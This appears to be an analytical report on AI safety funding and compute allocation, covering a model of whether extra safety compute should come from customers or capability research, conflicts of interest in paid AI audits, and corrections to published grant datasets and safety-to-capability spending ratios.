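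Even an inspector who could see every computing job would have to judge which ones counted as safety work, because safety work often improves capability as well. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model to give answers they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to teach AI systems what people want. It also made chatbots much more useful, and companies now treat it as a routine part of building them. A company could honestly classify a job that trains a model to follow instructions more reliably as either safety or capability work.

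Suppose a company uses 6% of its research computing for safety and a regulator demands 20%. The company could move 14 percentage points of its computing to new safety experiments, or it could relabel the same amount of existing work on reliability, instruction-following and resistance to misuse as safety research, and its report would look the same either way.

Evaluation is also hard to classify. A company might use the same set of programming problems to decide whether a model is safe to release, to advertise the model, and to train its successor. The OECD's rule of classifying an activity by its main purpose would help, but only the company knows the purpose, and it has a reason to name whichever one helps it meet the quota. Anthropic plans and assesses its computing as a total, not by individual workload, so an auditor there would have few records to work from.

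### Gan's model of who should pay

A company can get extra computing for safety by taking it from customers or from capability research, and quotas don't settle which source is better. In a November 2026 model, Gan compares how much risk each option removes for each unit of service that customers lose.

The model covers one laboratory during an 18-month "takeoff", from the point where AI can automate programming to the point where it outperforms top human experts. The laboratory divides all its computing between capability research, safety research and customers, starting at 50%, 5% and 45%. Total computing doubles every six months.

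In Gan's model, research speed depends on research computing raised to a power. The main case uses an exponent of one half, so a laboratory that halves its research share does research at about 71% of its former speed (the square root of one half is about 0.71). If the stock of chips stayed the same, 18 months of research would take about 25.5 months, a delay of 7.5 months. But the stock is growing, so a slower laboratory does its later research with more chips. In the model it finishes after 22.1 months, a delay of only 4.1 months.

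The laboratory could then give safety 30% of its computing instead of 5%. Gan assumes that half of the safety learning at the starting shares needs no dedicated computing, for example because the company learns from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety computing, so returns diminish here too. Six times as much computing would make safety learning about 1.7 times as fast.

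When a laboratory takes computing for safety from its customers, they get less service during the takeoff, but capability advances on schedule. Taking it from capability research delays every new capability, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each stage but also keeps the laboratory at each dangerous stage for longer. On balance, in Gan's main case, a unit of safety computing reduces risk by 25% more if it comes from research than from customers.

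Slower research also makes customers wait longer for better models, and it may make them wait longer for chips. Once the takeoff ends, capability research no longer needs its half of the computing, and customers might be able to use it. If they can, a delay hurts them a lot, but it hurts them much less if the chips suit only training or nobody wants that much service.

### The 63.5% threshold

Gan compares the two sources at an allocation of 50% for capability research, 14.8% for safety and 35.2% for customers. At this allocation, customers give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, all of it to fund safety. If the laboratory then needs slightly more safety computing, which source requires the smaller sacrifice depends on how much service improves when the takeoff ends.

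At this allocation the break-even improvement is about 34%. Gan assumes that the value of service grows with the square root of customers' share of computing, so a 34% improvement requires that share to grow by a factor of 1.343 squared, or about 1.8, from 35.2% to 63.5%. The computing for extra safety work should come from customers' share if they could use more than 63.5% of all computing after the takeoff, and from capability research if they could use less.

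Gan concludes that customers should pay if they could use all the freed chips, because their share of the computing would rise from 45% to 95% and the value of service would rise by 64%. If they could use no more than their original 45%, the value of service would rise by only 13%, so research should pay.

The threshold is much less certain than the decimal suggests. Each row of the next table changes one assumption.

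| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Main case | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of computing | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% | 46.6% |
| Research speed depends less on computing (exponent 0.3) | 98.2% |
| Research speed rises in proportion to computing (exponent 1) | 41.1% |
| Extra service loses value faster (exponent 0.25 instead of 0.5) | 239.9% |
| Extra service loses value more slowly (exponent 0.75) | 42.9% |

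A threshold above 100% means that research should be worthwhile no matter how much computing customers could use. Nobody knows the right exponent for research at the frontier, and how much value customers get from extra service is partly a matter of judgement, so a policymaker could reach either answer with defensible assumptions.

Gan argues that Anthropic's accounts point towards cutting capability research. The case for cutting should always hold when research's starting share exceeds 64%, and at least 73% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that 73% includes free users, safety work and internal use. Subtracting Tom's Hardware's upper estimate for free access leaves 66%, and removing 6% of that for safety leaves 62%, just below the threshold. Gan acknowledges that the true research share could be that low, so the accounts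 are inconclusive.

In the main case, when the laboratory spends computing on safety matters more than where that computing comes from. The assumed probability of catastrophe is 75% with no extra safety work, and spending a steady 14.8% of computing on safety reduces it to 57.7%. If the laboratory instead spends over a third of its computing on safety at the start and then tapers off, the probability falls to 51.0%, although customers give up the same amount. Allowing the laboratory to cut research as well lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point. Research cuts help more when customers give up more.

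### What the model leaves out

The 75% is an assumption that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also runs the model with 25%, which changes the risks but not the threshold. The model also assumes that each month of safety research removes a fair amount of risk. If it removed only a tenth as much, the threshold would fall to 38.2% and customers should pay in both of Gan's cases.

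The model has only one laboratory and represents a rival by a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. A real company that slows down might lose customers to a less careful competitor, which could raise the total risk. The model measures service as an index, not in money, so it can't show which customers would bear the cost or what they would pay.

Gan's model is of limited use in the dispute between basic safety research and evaluation, mainly because it has no separate share of computing for evaluation. In the model, all safety computing produces knowledge that lowers risk, and the regulator always knows how capable the AI systems are. A real laboratory has to spend some computing on measuring capabilities and checking whether safety methods work, and the model can't be used to work out how much should go to those checks.

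The model does give one reason to value better measurement. Gan tests spending rules that a regulator fixes in advance, without knowing how safety research works, against 13 possibilities for how it works. In the ten where safety work doesn't advance capability, the fixed rule does almost as well as an informed choice, trailing by at most 0.15 percentage points at the 11.5% cost. Where safety work does advance capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points, because the regulator could have required much more safety work for the same delay. It is therefore most useful for the regulator to know whether safety work also advances capability, though this overlap also makes a quota hard to verify.

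### Evaluation that companies buy

Outside organizations also evaluate companies' models, some without charging a fee. AISI and CAISI test models at public expense, and METR has said that it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Private firms charge for red teaming and security tests, usually under contracts that neither side publishes, so nobody can calculate the industry's total spending on outside testing.

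Laws are starting to create demand for AI audits. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and California has turned to a registry of auditors. A registry makes auditors easier to find and, if the state can remove them from it, gives them a reason to protect their standing. Neither measure establishes that an auditor's tests are any good.

Companies have made voluntary promises too. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, includes independent auditors and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord doesn't specify how much computing power should go to safety research, so an auditor could check a company's controls without asking how it divides its chips. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own initiative, but wants other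 measures to slow AI development to apply across the industry.

Most of this money will probably go to testing services. A company that needs a certificate by the end of the year wants an established test and a clear result. It has little reason to pay its auditor to spend six months finding out whether the test is valid, especially if competitors would benefit from the answer.

### When the tested company pays

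An evaluator that depends on the tested company for income has reasons to be lenient, even if nobody lies, because it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. The company can choose the evaluator with the least demanding methods, limit which versions of a model the evaluator sees, or require permission to publish. Over time, strict evaluators may lose business to lenient ones, which may sincerely believe in their own standards.

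The best evidence on this problem comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported much more accurately, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

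AI audits could copy most of this. Companies would pay into a common fund, and a regulator would assign auditors and set their fees. If five companies paid $2 million each and the regulator kept 10% for repeat audits, that $1 million might pay a second team to test some of the same models without seeing the first team's results. Repeat audits would discourage leniency and contribute to evaluation science, as the national institutes' joint tests do.

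Pollution auditing would be an imperfect model for AI. A pollution inspector can repeat a reading with the same instrument and compare it with a legal limit, while AI auditors often lack both an agreed test and an agreed limit. Randomly assigning auditors also works only if there are enough competent firms, and few firms employ the specialists needed to test for biological weapons risk.

Gasser and colleagues propose using several evaluators with different incentives. This would also reduce the problem, because a government institute, a non-profit and a paid auditor are unlikely to share all the same weaknesses. Their article in Issues in Science and Technology also describes US Food and Drug Administration guidance that might help with models that change after an audit. Under the guidance, the maker of an AI medical device sets out in advance how it may modify the device and how it will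 validate each change. An AI company could similarly have to agree beforehand which updates would require a new audit.

Evaluators depend on AI companies for access even when the companies don't fund them. AISI doesn't rely on company fees, but it still needs companies to provide unreleased models and enough information to test them properly. A company that dislikes a result could offer less next time. A legal right to inspect models would protect evaluators from that, as would a rule letting them publish any restrictions a company imposes.

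### Venture money for AI security

Investors are funding some of the firms that sell AI safety services. One hand-collected dataset on the history of AI safety records about $268 million of venture investment in safety start-ups, including Goodfire, which works on interpretability. Other firms, such as Gray Swan AI and Virtue AI, work on AI security and evaluation. A bank that wants to protect its customer-service chatbot can buy simulated attacks on it, and perhaps a filter to block the attacks that succeeded.

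Venture-funded firms can build products such as filters quickly and keep them up to date, since customers stop paying when a filter no longer works. Venture funding is less suited to evaluation science. A security firm's best attacks are part of what it sells, so it has reason to keep them secret, which prevents other researchers from checking its results. A firm that sells both the test and the filter also has reason to test mainly for problems its filter can fix.

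## What totals across funders show and where they mislead

Adding up every funder's grants is an obvious way to find out how safety money is divided. The widest attempt is a hand-collected dataset of 323 events in the field's history, published in July 2026. It lists $763.6 million in itemised grants since 2005 and assigns $680.0 million of that to a kind of work. Of the assigned money, $326.1 million (48%) went to fieldbuilding, $96.7 million (14%) to evaluation and $1.04 million (0.2%) to interpretability.

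In these figures, evaluation looks modestly funded and interpretability looks severely underfunded. Both impressions depend on how the author categorized a few very large entries and on which grants are missing.

### Inside the 323-event dataset

The dataset covers foundings, papers and policy decisions as well as grants. It lists a year, an actor, a kind of work, a source and a level of confidence for each event, and an amount where money was involved. It divides the money into four groups, with no combined total: itemised grants, funders' annual totals, $268.5 million of venture capital, and a mixture of pledges, budgets and estimates. Keeping these separate is sensible because, for example, the FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million at its launch, but the dataset has only $18.7 million in named grants from it.

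The author acknowledges the data's weaknesses. The number of events in a year reflects how hard the author searched, and the search was much more thorough for 2024 and 2025 than for the early years. Recipients appear only in free text, so the grants are hard to sort by organisation. The "grants" listed for the British taskforce, ARIA, Canada and Australia are programme budgets, not payments, and they add up to about $255 million, a third of the itemised total.

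The dataset also has only 79 entries, averaging nearly $10 million each, whereas one analysis of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants found a median of about $257,000. Most small grants must therefore be missing or combined into lump sums. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $144 million equals the sum of its announced yearly totals from 2020 to 2025. Those totals include other causes, since the dataset lists $42.3 million for 2023, while a separate estimate put the fund's AI safety giving that year at about $30 million.

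That fund mostly gives general support, but only $83.6 million in the whole dataset is not assigned to a kind of work. The author must therefore have assigned at least $60 million of the fund's money to specific kinds of work.

The gap for Open Philanthropy is more serious. Its itemised grants come to $176.8 million, while its annual totals add up to about $304.5 million. Only the itemised grants are sorted by kind of work, so the published split leaves out about 42% of what the field's largest donor gave.

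The dataset's total for interpretability funding is too low because it omits a large grant. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, $2.6 million for interpretability research, two and a half times the dataset's total for the subject. The most striking finding drawn from the dataset is that interpretability gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its funding would predict. Adding the missing grant cuts this to about 11 times. Counting venture capital as well, including Goodfire's $50 million, would eliminate the gap, although grant totals exclude equity for good reasons.

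### Reclassifying the evaluation money

The evaluation total has only seven sources:

| Source of evaluation money | $ million |
|---|---|
| Canada's AI safety institute | 36.5 |
| Australia's AI safety institute | 19.7 |
| US AI Safety Institute | 10.0 |
| EU AI Office | 9.8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10.0 |
| AI Safety Fund | 9.2 |
| Open Philanthropy | 1.5 |

The first four entries are government budgets totaling about $76 million. The author counts each entirely as evaluation, although Canada's institute also funds safety research and Australia's advises ministers. Without these budgets, $20.7 million remains. The American entry covers only 2024, even though Congress provided the same amount in each of the next two years.

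The dataset counts Canada's and Australia's budgets as evaluation, but it counts Britain's £100 million taskforce (about $125 million at the dataset's exchange rate), which became AISI, as fieldbuilding. That label is defensible because the British government was creating an institution and hiring its staff in 2023, but Canada and Australia were also creating institutions. If their budgets count as evaluation, Britain's should too, which would more than double the evaluation total.

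The $1.5 million figure for Open Philanthropy's evaluation funding is clearly too low. The October 2024 count of its public grants found about $19 million for evaluation in that year alone. The next table assumes that the $19 million includes the $1.5 million, so the correction adds $17.5 million.

| Treatment | Evaluation, $ million | All assigned money, $ million | Evaluation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
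| As published | 96.7 | 680.0 | 14% |
| Four government budgets no longer count as evaluation | 20.7 | 680.0 | 3% |
| Four government budgets and the British taskforce left out entirely | 20.7 | 479.0 | 4% |
| The same, with Open Philanthropy corrected | 38.2 | 496.5 | 8% |
| Only Open Philanthropy corrected | 114.2 | 697.5 | 16% |
| Only the British taskforce moved to evaluation | 221.7 | 680.0 | 33% |
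| Taskforce moved and Open Philanthropy corrected | 239.2 | 697.5 | 34% |

Evaluation's share ranges from 3% to 34% across the seven treatments. The last seems best for evaluation loosely defined, because it treats the national institutes alike and corrects a known omission. It still overstates the share, since AISI and its counterparts also do other work. Using the $25 million that Open Philanthropy itself reported for agent benchmarks in 2024 would add less than one percentage point.

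None of these shares is for evaluation science alone, because the institutes also run tests as a service. The author describes only Schmidt Sciences' $10 million, or 1.5% of the assigned total, as money for the science of evaluation. Even that classification is doubtful, because Schmidt Sciences describes the programme as foundational research on AI safety.

Evaluation's share depends on the choice of years almost as much as on the classification. Nearly all of the $96.7 million for evaluation dates from 2024 and 2025, but the 14% figure is its share of grants going back two decades. Evaluation's share is about 29% of the roughly $335 million in itemised grants that the dataset records from 2024 onwards. The same $96.7 million can therefore be used to argue that evaluation has recently taken over or that it has always been neglected.

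Three conclusions hold up under every treatment in the table:

- Evaluation received less than half of the assigned money over the whole period. This is true even without fieldbuilding in the total, when the highest share is 48%.
- Fieldbuilding received at least 29%, so a large part of the money went to people and institutions whose later work could be of any kind.
- The recorded evaluation money is recent. The author lists none before 2024, and moving the British taskforce would only add money from 2023. Some small earlier grants are missing from the category, such as $325,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2023 to the team that became METR.

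A fourth finding is that governments supplied most of the evaluation money, between 67% and 91%, in every treatment that counts government budgets at all.

Some of the dataset's main findings are unreliable. Fieldbuilding is no longer the largest category once the British taskforce is counted under evaluation, which then exceeds fieldbuilding by about $20 million. The claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is also doubtful. The dataset includes about $339 million of government money in all, mostly in multi-year budgets, while Coefficient Giving alone has since reported commitments of $519 million for 2024 and 2025.

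The dataset cannot show the split between basic safety research and evaluation, which critics care about most. The $257 million left after fieldbuilding and evaluation covers everything from interpretability to policy research, including an unspecified amount of basic safety research. Some basic safety research is probably counted under fieldbuilding too.

The dataset also has no payments for 2026. In August of that year, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, almost half as much as all the itemised grants since 2005, so any division based on the earlier grants may already be out of date.

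### What researchers publish

Counting papers avoids some of these problems, because a paper has a topic even when the grant behind it was for general support. One project used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. The 2026 data cover only two of the conferences, because the third had not yet taken place. The project classified 2,328 of the papers as AI safety papers. The table groups the project's 17 topics into broader kinds of work.

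| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, alignment training, scalable oversight and agent foundations | 1,305 | 56% |
| Adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberately misleading inputs) | 298 | 13% |
| Red teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 252 | 11% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2% |
| Other topics | 132 | 6% |

Most of the first group is basic safety research, though a paper on alignment training may only describe an improvement to a commercial chatbot. Evaluation's share is 2% if only tests for dangerous capabilities count, and 15% if red teaming is included too. By this measure, basic research is well ahead.

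Conference papers underrepresent some kinds of work, however. A testing group can publish its findings as a report, and an AI company may put findings in the documents that accompany a model. The collection has only nine papers on AI control, yet Redwood Research, which is known for that subject, received over $70 million from Coefficient in 2026. An estimate of spending on control based on paper counts would be badly wrong.

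The papers are better evidence of how much research the funders' totals leave out. Of about 2,300 safety papers with full text available, roughly 600 had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder on the project's list. In 2026 the figure was 150 out of 954, or 16%. The project probably missed some links, but most of the researchers seem to work outside the safety organisations, presumably paid by universities, companies or general science grants. A cut to the US National Science Foundation could therefore reduce safety research without changing any total for safety funding.

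Interpretability is the largest single topic, with 657 papers (28%), but it accounts for only 0.2% of the funding in these totals. That gap is easier to explain if companies and universities pay for most of the work.

### Safety's share of all AI research

The usual figure for safety's share of AI research, 2%, comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022 and estimated that they made up 2% of AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023 and gave the same share.

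The latest data, which cover 2019 to 2024, imply that safety makes up a slightly higher share of AI research, about 2.8%. ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with an American author and puts them at 21% of all safety articles, so the total is about 56,000. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles.

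The rise from 2% to 2.8% may not be real. In the previous edition, about 13,500 of 45,000 safety articles (30%) had an American author. The new edition has fewer such articles, even though it drops an early year with little research and adds a later one with much more. ETO improved its data on authors' affiliations between editions, so the two are not strictly comparable.

ETO also uses a very broad definition, which includes algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning. To train its classifier, ETO labelled articles automatically with simple rules, such as keywords, and kept rules whose labels were right at least 74% of the time in a test sample. It warns that the classifier sometimes flags articles unrelated to safety.

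The conference papers show that the 2% figure was about right for the period it described. From 2019 to 2024, 585 of 31,566 accepted papers (1.9%) were about safety, on a much narrower definition than ETO's. The share then rose to 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, so people who still quote 2% are probably understating safety's share of current research, at least at the leading conferences.

### Counting people

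In 2025, an analyst estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy and other non-technical work. The analyst's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. The staff count for each organisation was an informed guess based on its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

A reader soon found that one organisation was in the list twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. Another noticed that the analyst had always revised past years upward, and suggested that the current number could be 50% to 100% too low. Staff at large companies are especially hard to count, because many engineers there do some safety work without being on a safety team.

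The three largest technical groups by headcount were miscellaneous research, the safety of language models, and interpretability. Someone who designs tests for deception in chatbots could belong in either of the first two, so headcount is a poor measure of evaluation's share. Interpretability ranks near the top by both papers and staff, so $1 million of grants is unlikely to be its only funding.

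The headcount and the paper counts also cover different people. If 600 researchers had written ETO's 56,000 articles over six years, each would have written more than 15 a year. The headcount includes only specialists at known safety organisations, while ETO includes any academic whose article touches on the subject.

### Safety money beside AI money

Any comparison of safety funding with total AI spending depends on the year and definition chosen for each. Fortune (2026) reported in February that countries and corporations were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the AI race. For safety, the philanthropic funders with known figures gave or committed about $500 million in 2025. AISI's final budget for 2025/26 adds about $92 million and CAISI's another $10 million, for a total of about $600 million. This total may count some philanthropic money twice, and it leaves out several governments.

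On that basis, if the world spent $300 billion on AI in 2025, it spent $500 for each dollar of outside safety funding. Each $100 billion more or less would change that figure by about $167.

That ratio is less informative than it looks. Much of the AI money buys data centres, which last for years, while a grant pays for a year or two of salaries. Spread over five years, a $100 billion data centre would count as $20 billion a year. Some of the computing also runs safety experiments, and some serves customers, who want their questions answered and may not care whether next year's model is more powerful.

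The $600 million also leaves out what AI companies spend on safety themselves. An older estimate put this at $32 million a year for four companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. That figure was the likely size of each safety team multiplied by the average cost of an employee, so it barely allowed for computing. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026, which suggests that it alone spends far more than $32 million a year.

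The gap is 500 to 1 between a whole industry's investment and outside safety funding, and 16 to 1 between two uses of the same chips within one company. The second ratio covers only that company, which takes safety relatively seriously.

### Where the famous ratios come from

People have been quoting ratios like these for about a decade, and the ratios have grown. A 2017 answer to the question *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on, say, AI research?* put funding for AI research at something like 100 times funding for AI safety research. One estimate of safety spending that year was $9 million, which would imply $900 million for AI research. That is believable if "AI research" means academic and laboratory research, excluding company spending on products and data centres.

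More recent versions of the ratio usually compare safety spending with much broader spending. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* gives a range of 200 to 1,200 dollars for each dollar spent on safety, depending on how one counts. Shortform's summary of a podcast with the technology critic Tristan Harris attributes a ratio of 2,000 to 1 to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The summary repeats Harris's account of Russell's figure and gives no year for it.

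The ratio of 10,000 to 1 is harder to trace to any calculation. It may come from confusion with similar numbers about how much should be spent on safety. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), summarised work by the Stanford economist Charles Jones and concluded that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much on safety as the whole world did in 2024. A reader could easily mistake that for the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending.

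Jones starts from what the US government will pay to prevent deaths. If it values a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. He spreads that over about ten years, adjusts for how well the spending is likely to work, and recommends spending 1% to 8% of American GDP a year. He told Stanford GSB (2026) that he couldn't give the exact number, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His reasoning doesn't involve the amount companies spend on making AI more powerful.

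The multiples are rough. Impatient_Longtermist divided $290 billion and $1.5 trillion by just over $100 million, an estimate of global safety spending in 2024. Coefficient has since reported committing $168 million that year by itself, which would reduce the lower multiple to about 1,700. The $1.5 trillion figure is also a little odd, because if 1% of GDP is $290 billion, 8% is about $2.3 trillion.

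A simple way to test any of these ratios is to calculate the AI spending it implies. The next table does this for safety spending of $100 million, the low estimate for 2024, and $600 million, the rough total for 2025.

| Claimed ratio | AI spending required if safety gets $100 million | If safety gets $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | $10 billion | $60 billion |
| 200 to 1 | $20 billion | $120 billion |
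| 1,200 to 1 | $120 billion | $720 billion |
| 2,000 to 1 | $200 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| 10,000 to 1 | $1 trillion | $6 trillion |

With AI spending in the hundreds of billions of dollars, Globaia's range is reasonable for outside safety funding in 2025. The 2,000 to 1 ratio could have been true for 2024 only if the very low safety estimate were right. The 10,000 to 1 ratio doesn't hold in either year, because it would require AI spending above the hundreds of billions even with the low safety estimate, and $6 trillion with the higher one.

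Advocates of more safety funding can make their case without the largest ratio, since 500 to 1 is already lopsided. But no ratio can show how much safety work is enough. If one good experiment could prevent a disaster, its cost would not depend on the price of data centres. These ratios also can't help a funder choose between basic safety research and evaluation, because they count both as safety spending.

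### What funders and companies would need to publish

A sound comparison needs fairly ordinary information, most of which the organisations involved already have or could estimate:

- Recipients would report each year how much they spent on basic safety research, evaluation science, running tests, safeguards and fieldbuilding. They would also name the sources of their money.
- Funders would list each grant with its period, its conditions and the amount paid each year, and mark money they passed to other grant-makers.
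- Government institutes would publish actual spending as well as budgets, and separate staff time spent on running tests from time spent on improving them.
- AI companies would report computing and staff for safety over a full year, next to their totals for research. Work that serves both safety and capability would get its own line.

Reports from recipients on how they spent their money would help most, because a funder that gives general support to FAR.AI or METR doesn't know in advance how it will be used. Counting what recipients spend would also remove most of the double counting, since each dollar is spent only once. This would require some extra bookkeeping, which a five-person organisation might reasonably resent, so funders could ask small recipients only for rough percentages.

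Companies are the funders least likely to share information. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders can still estimate how much computing went into training a model, but they can't tell which experiments were for safety.

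Regulation might change that. As Gan notes, the AI Futures Project proposes a minimum share of computing for transparent safety research, and a company would have to publish its share to show that it met the minimum. If the rule also required a separate figure for evaluation, it would produce the first regular data on how an AI company divides its safety work.
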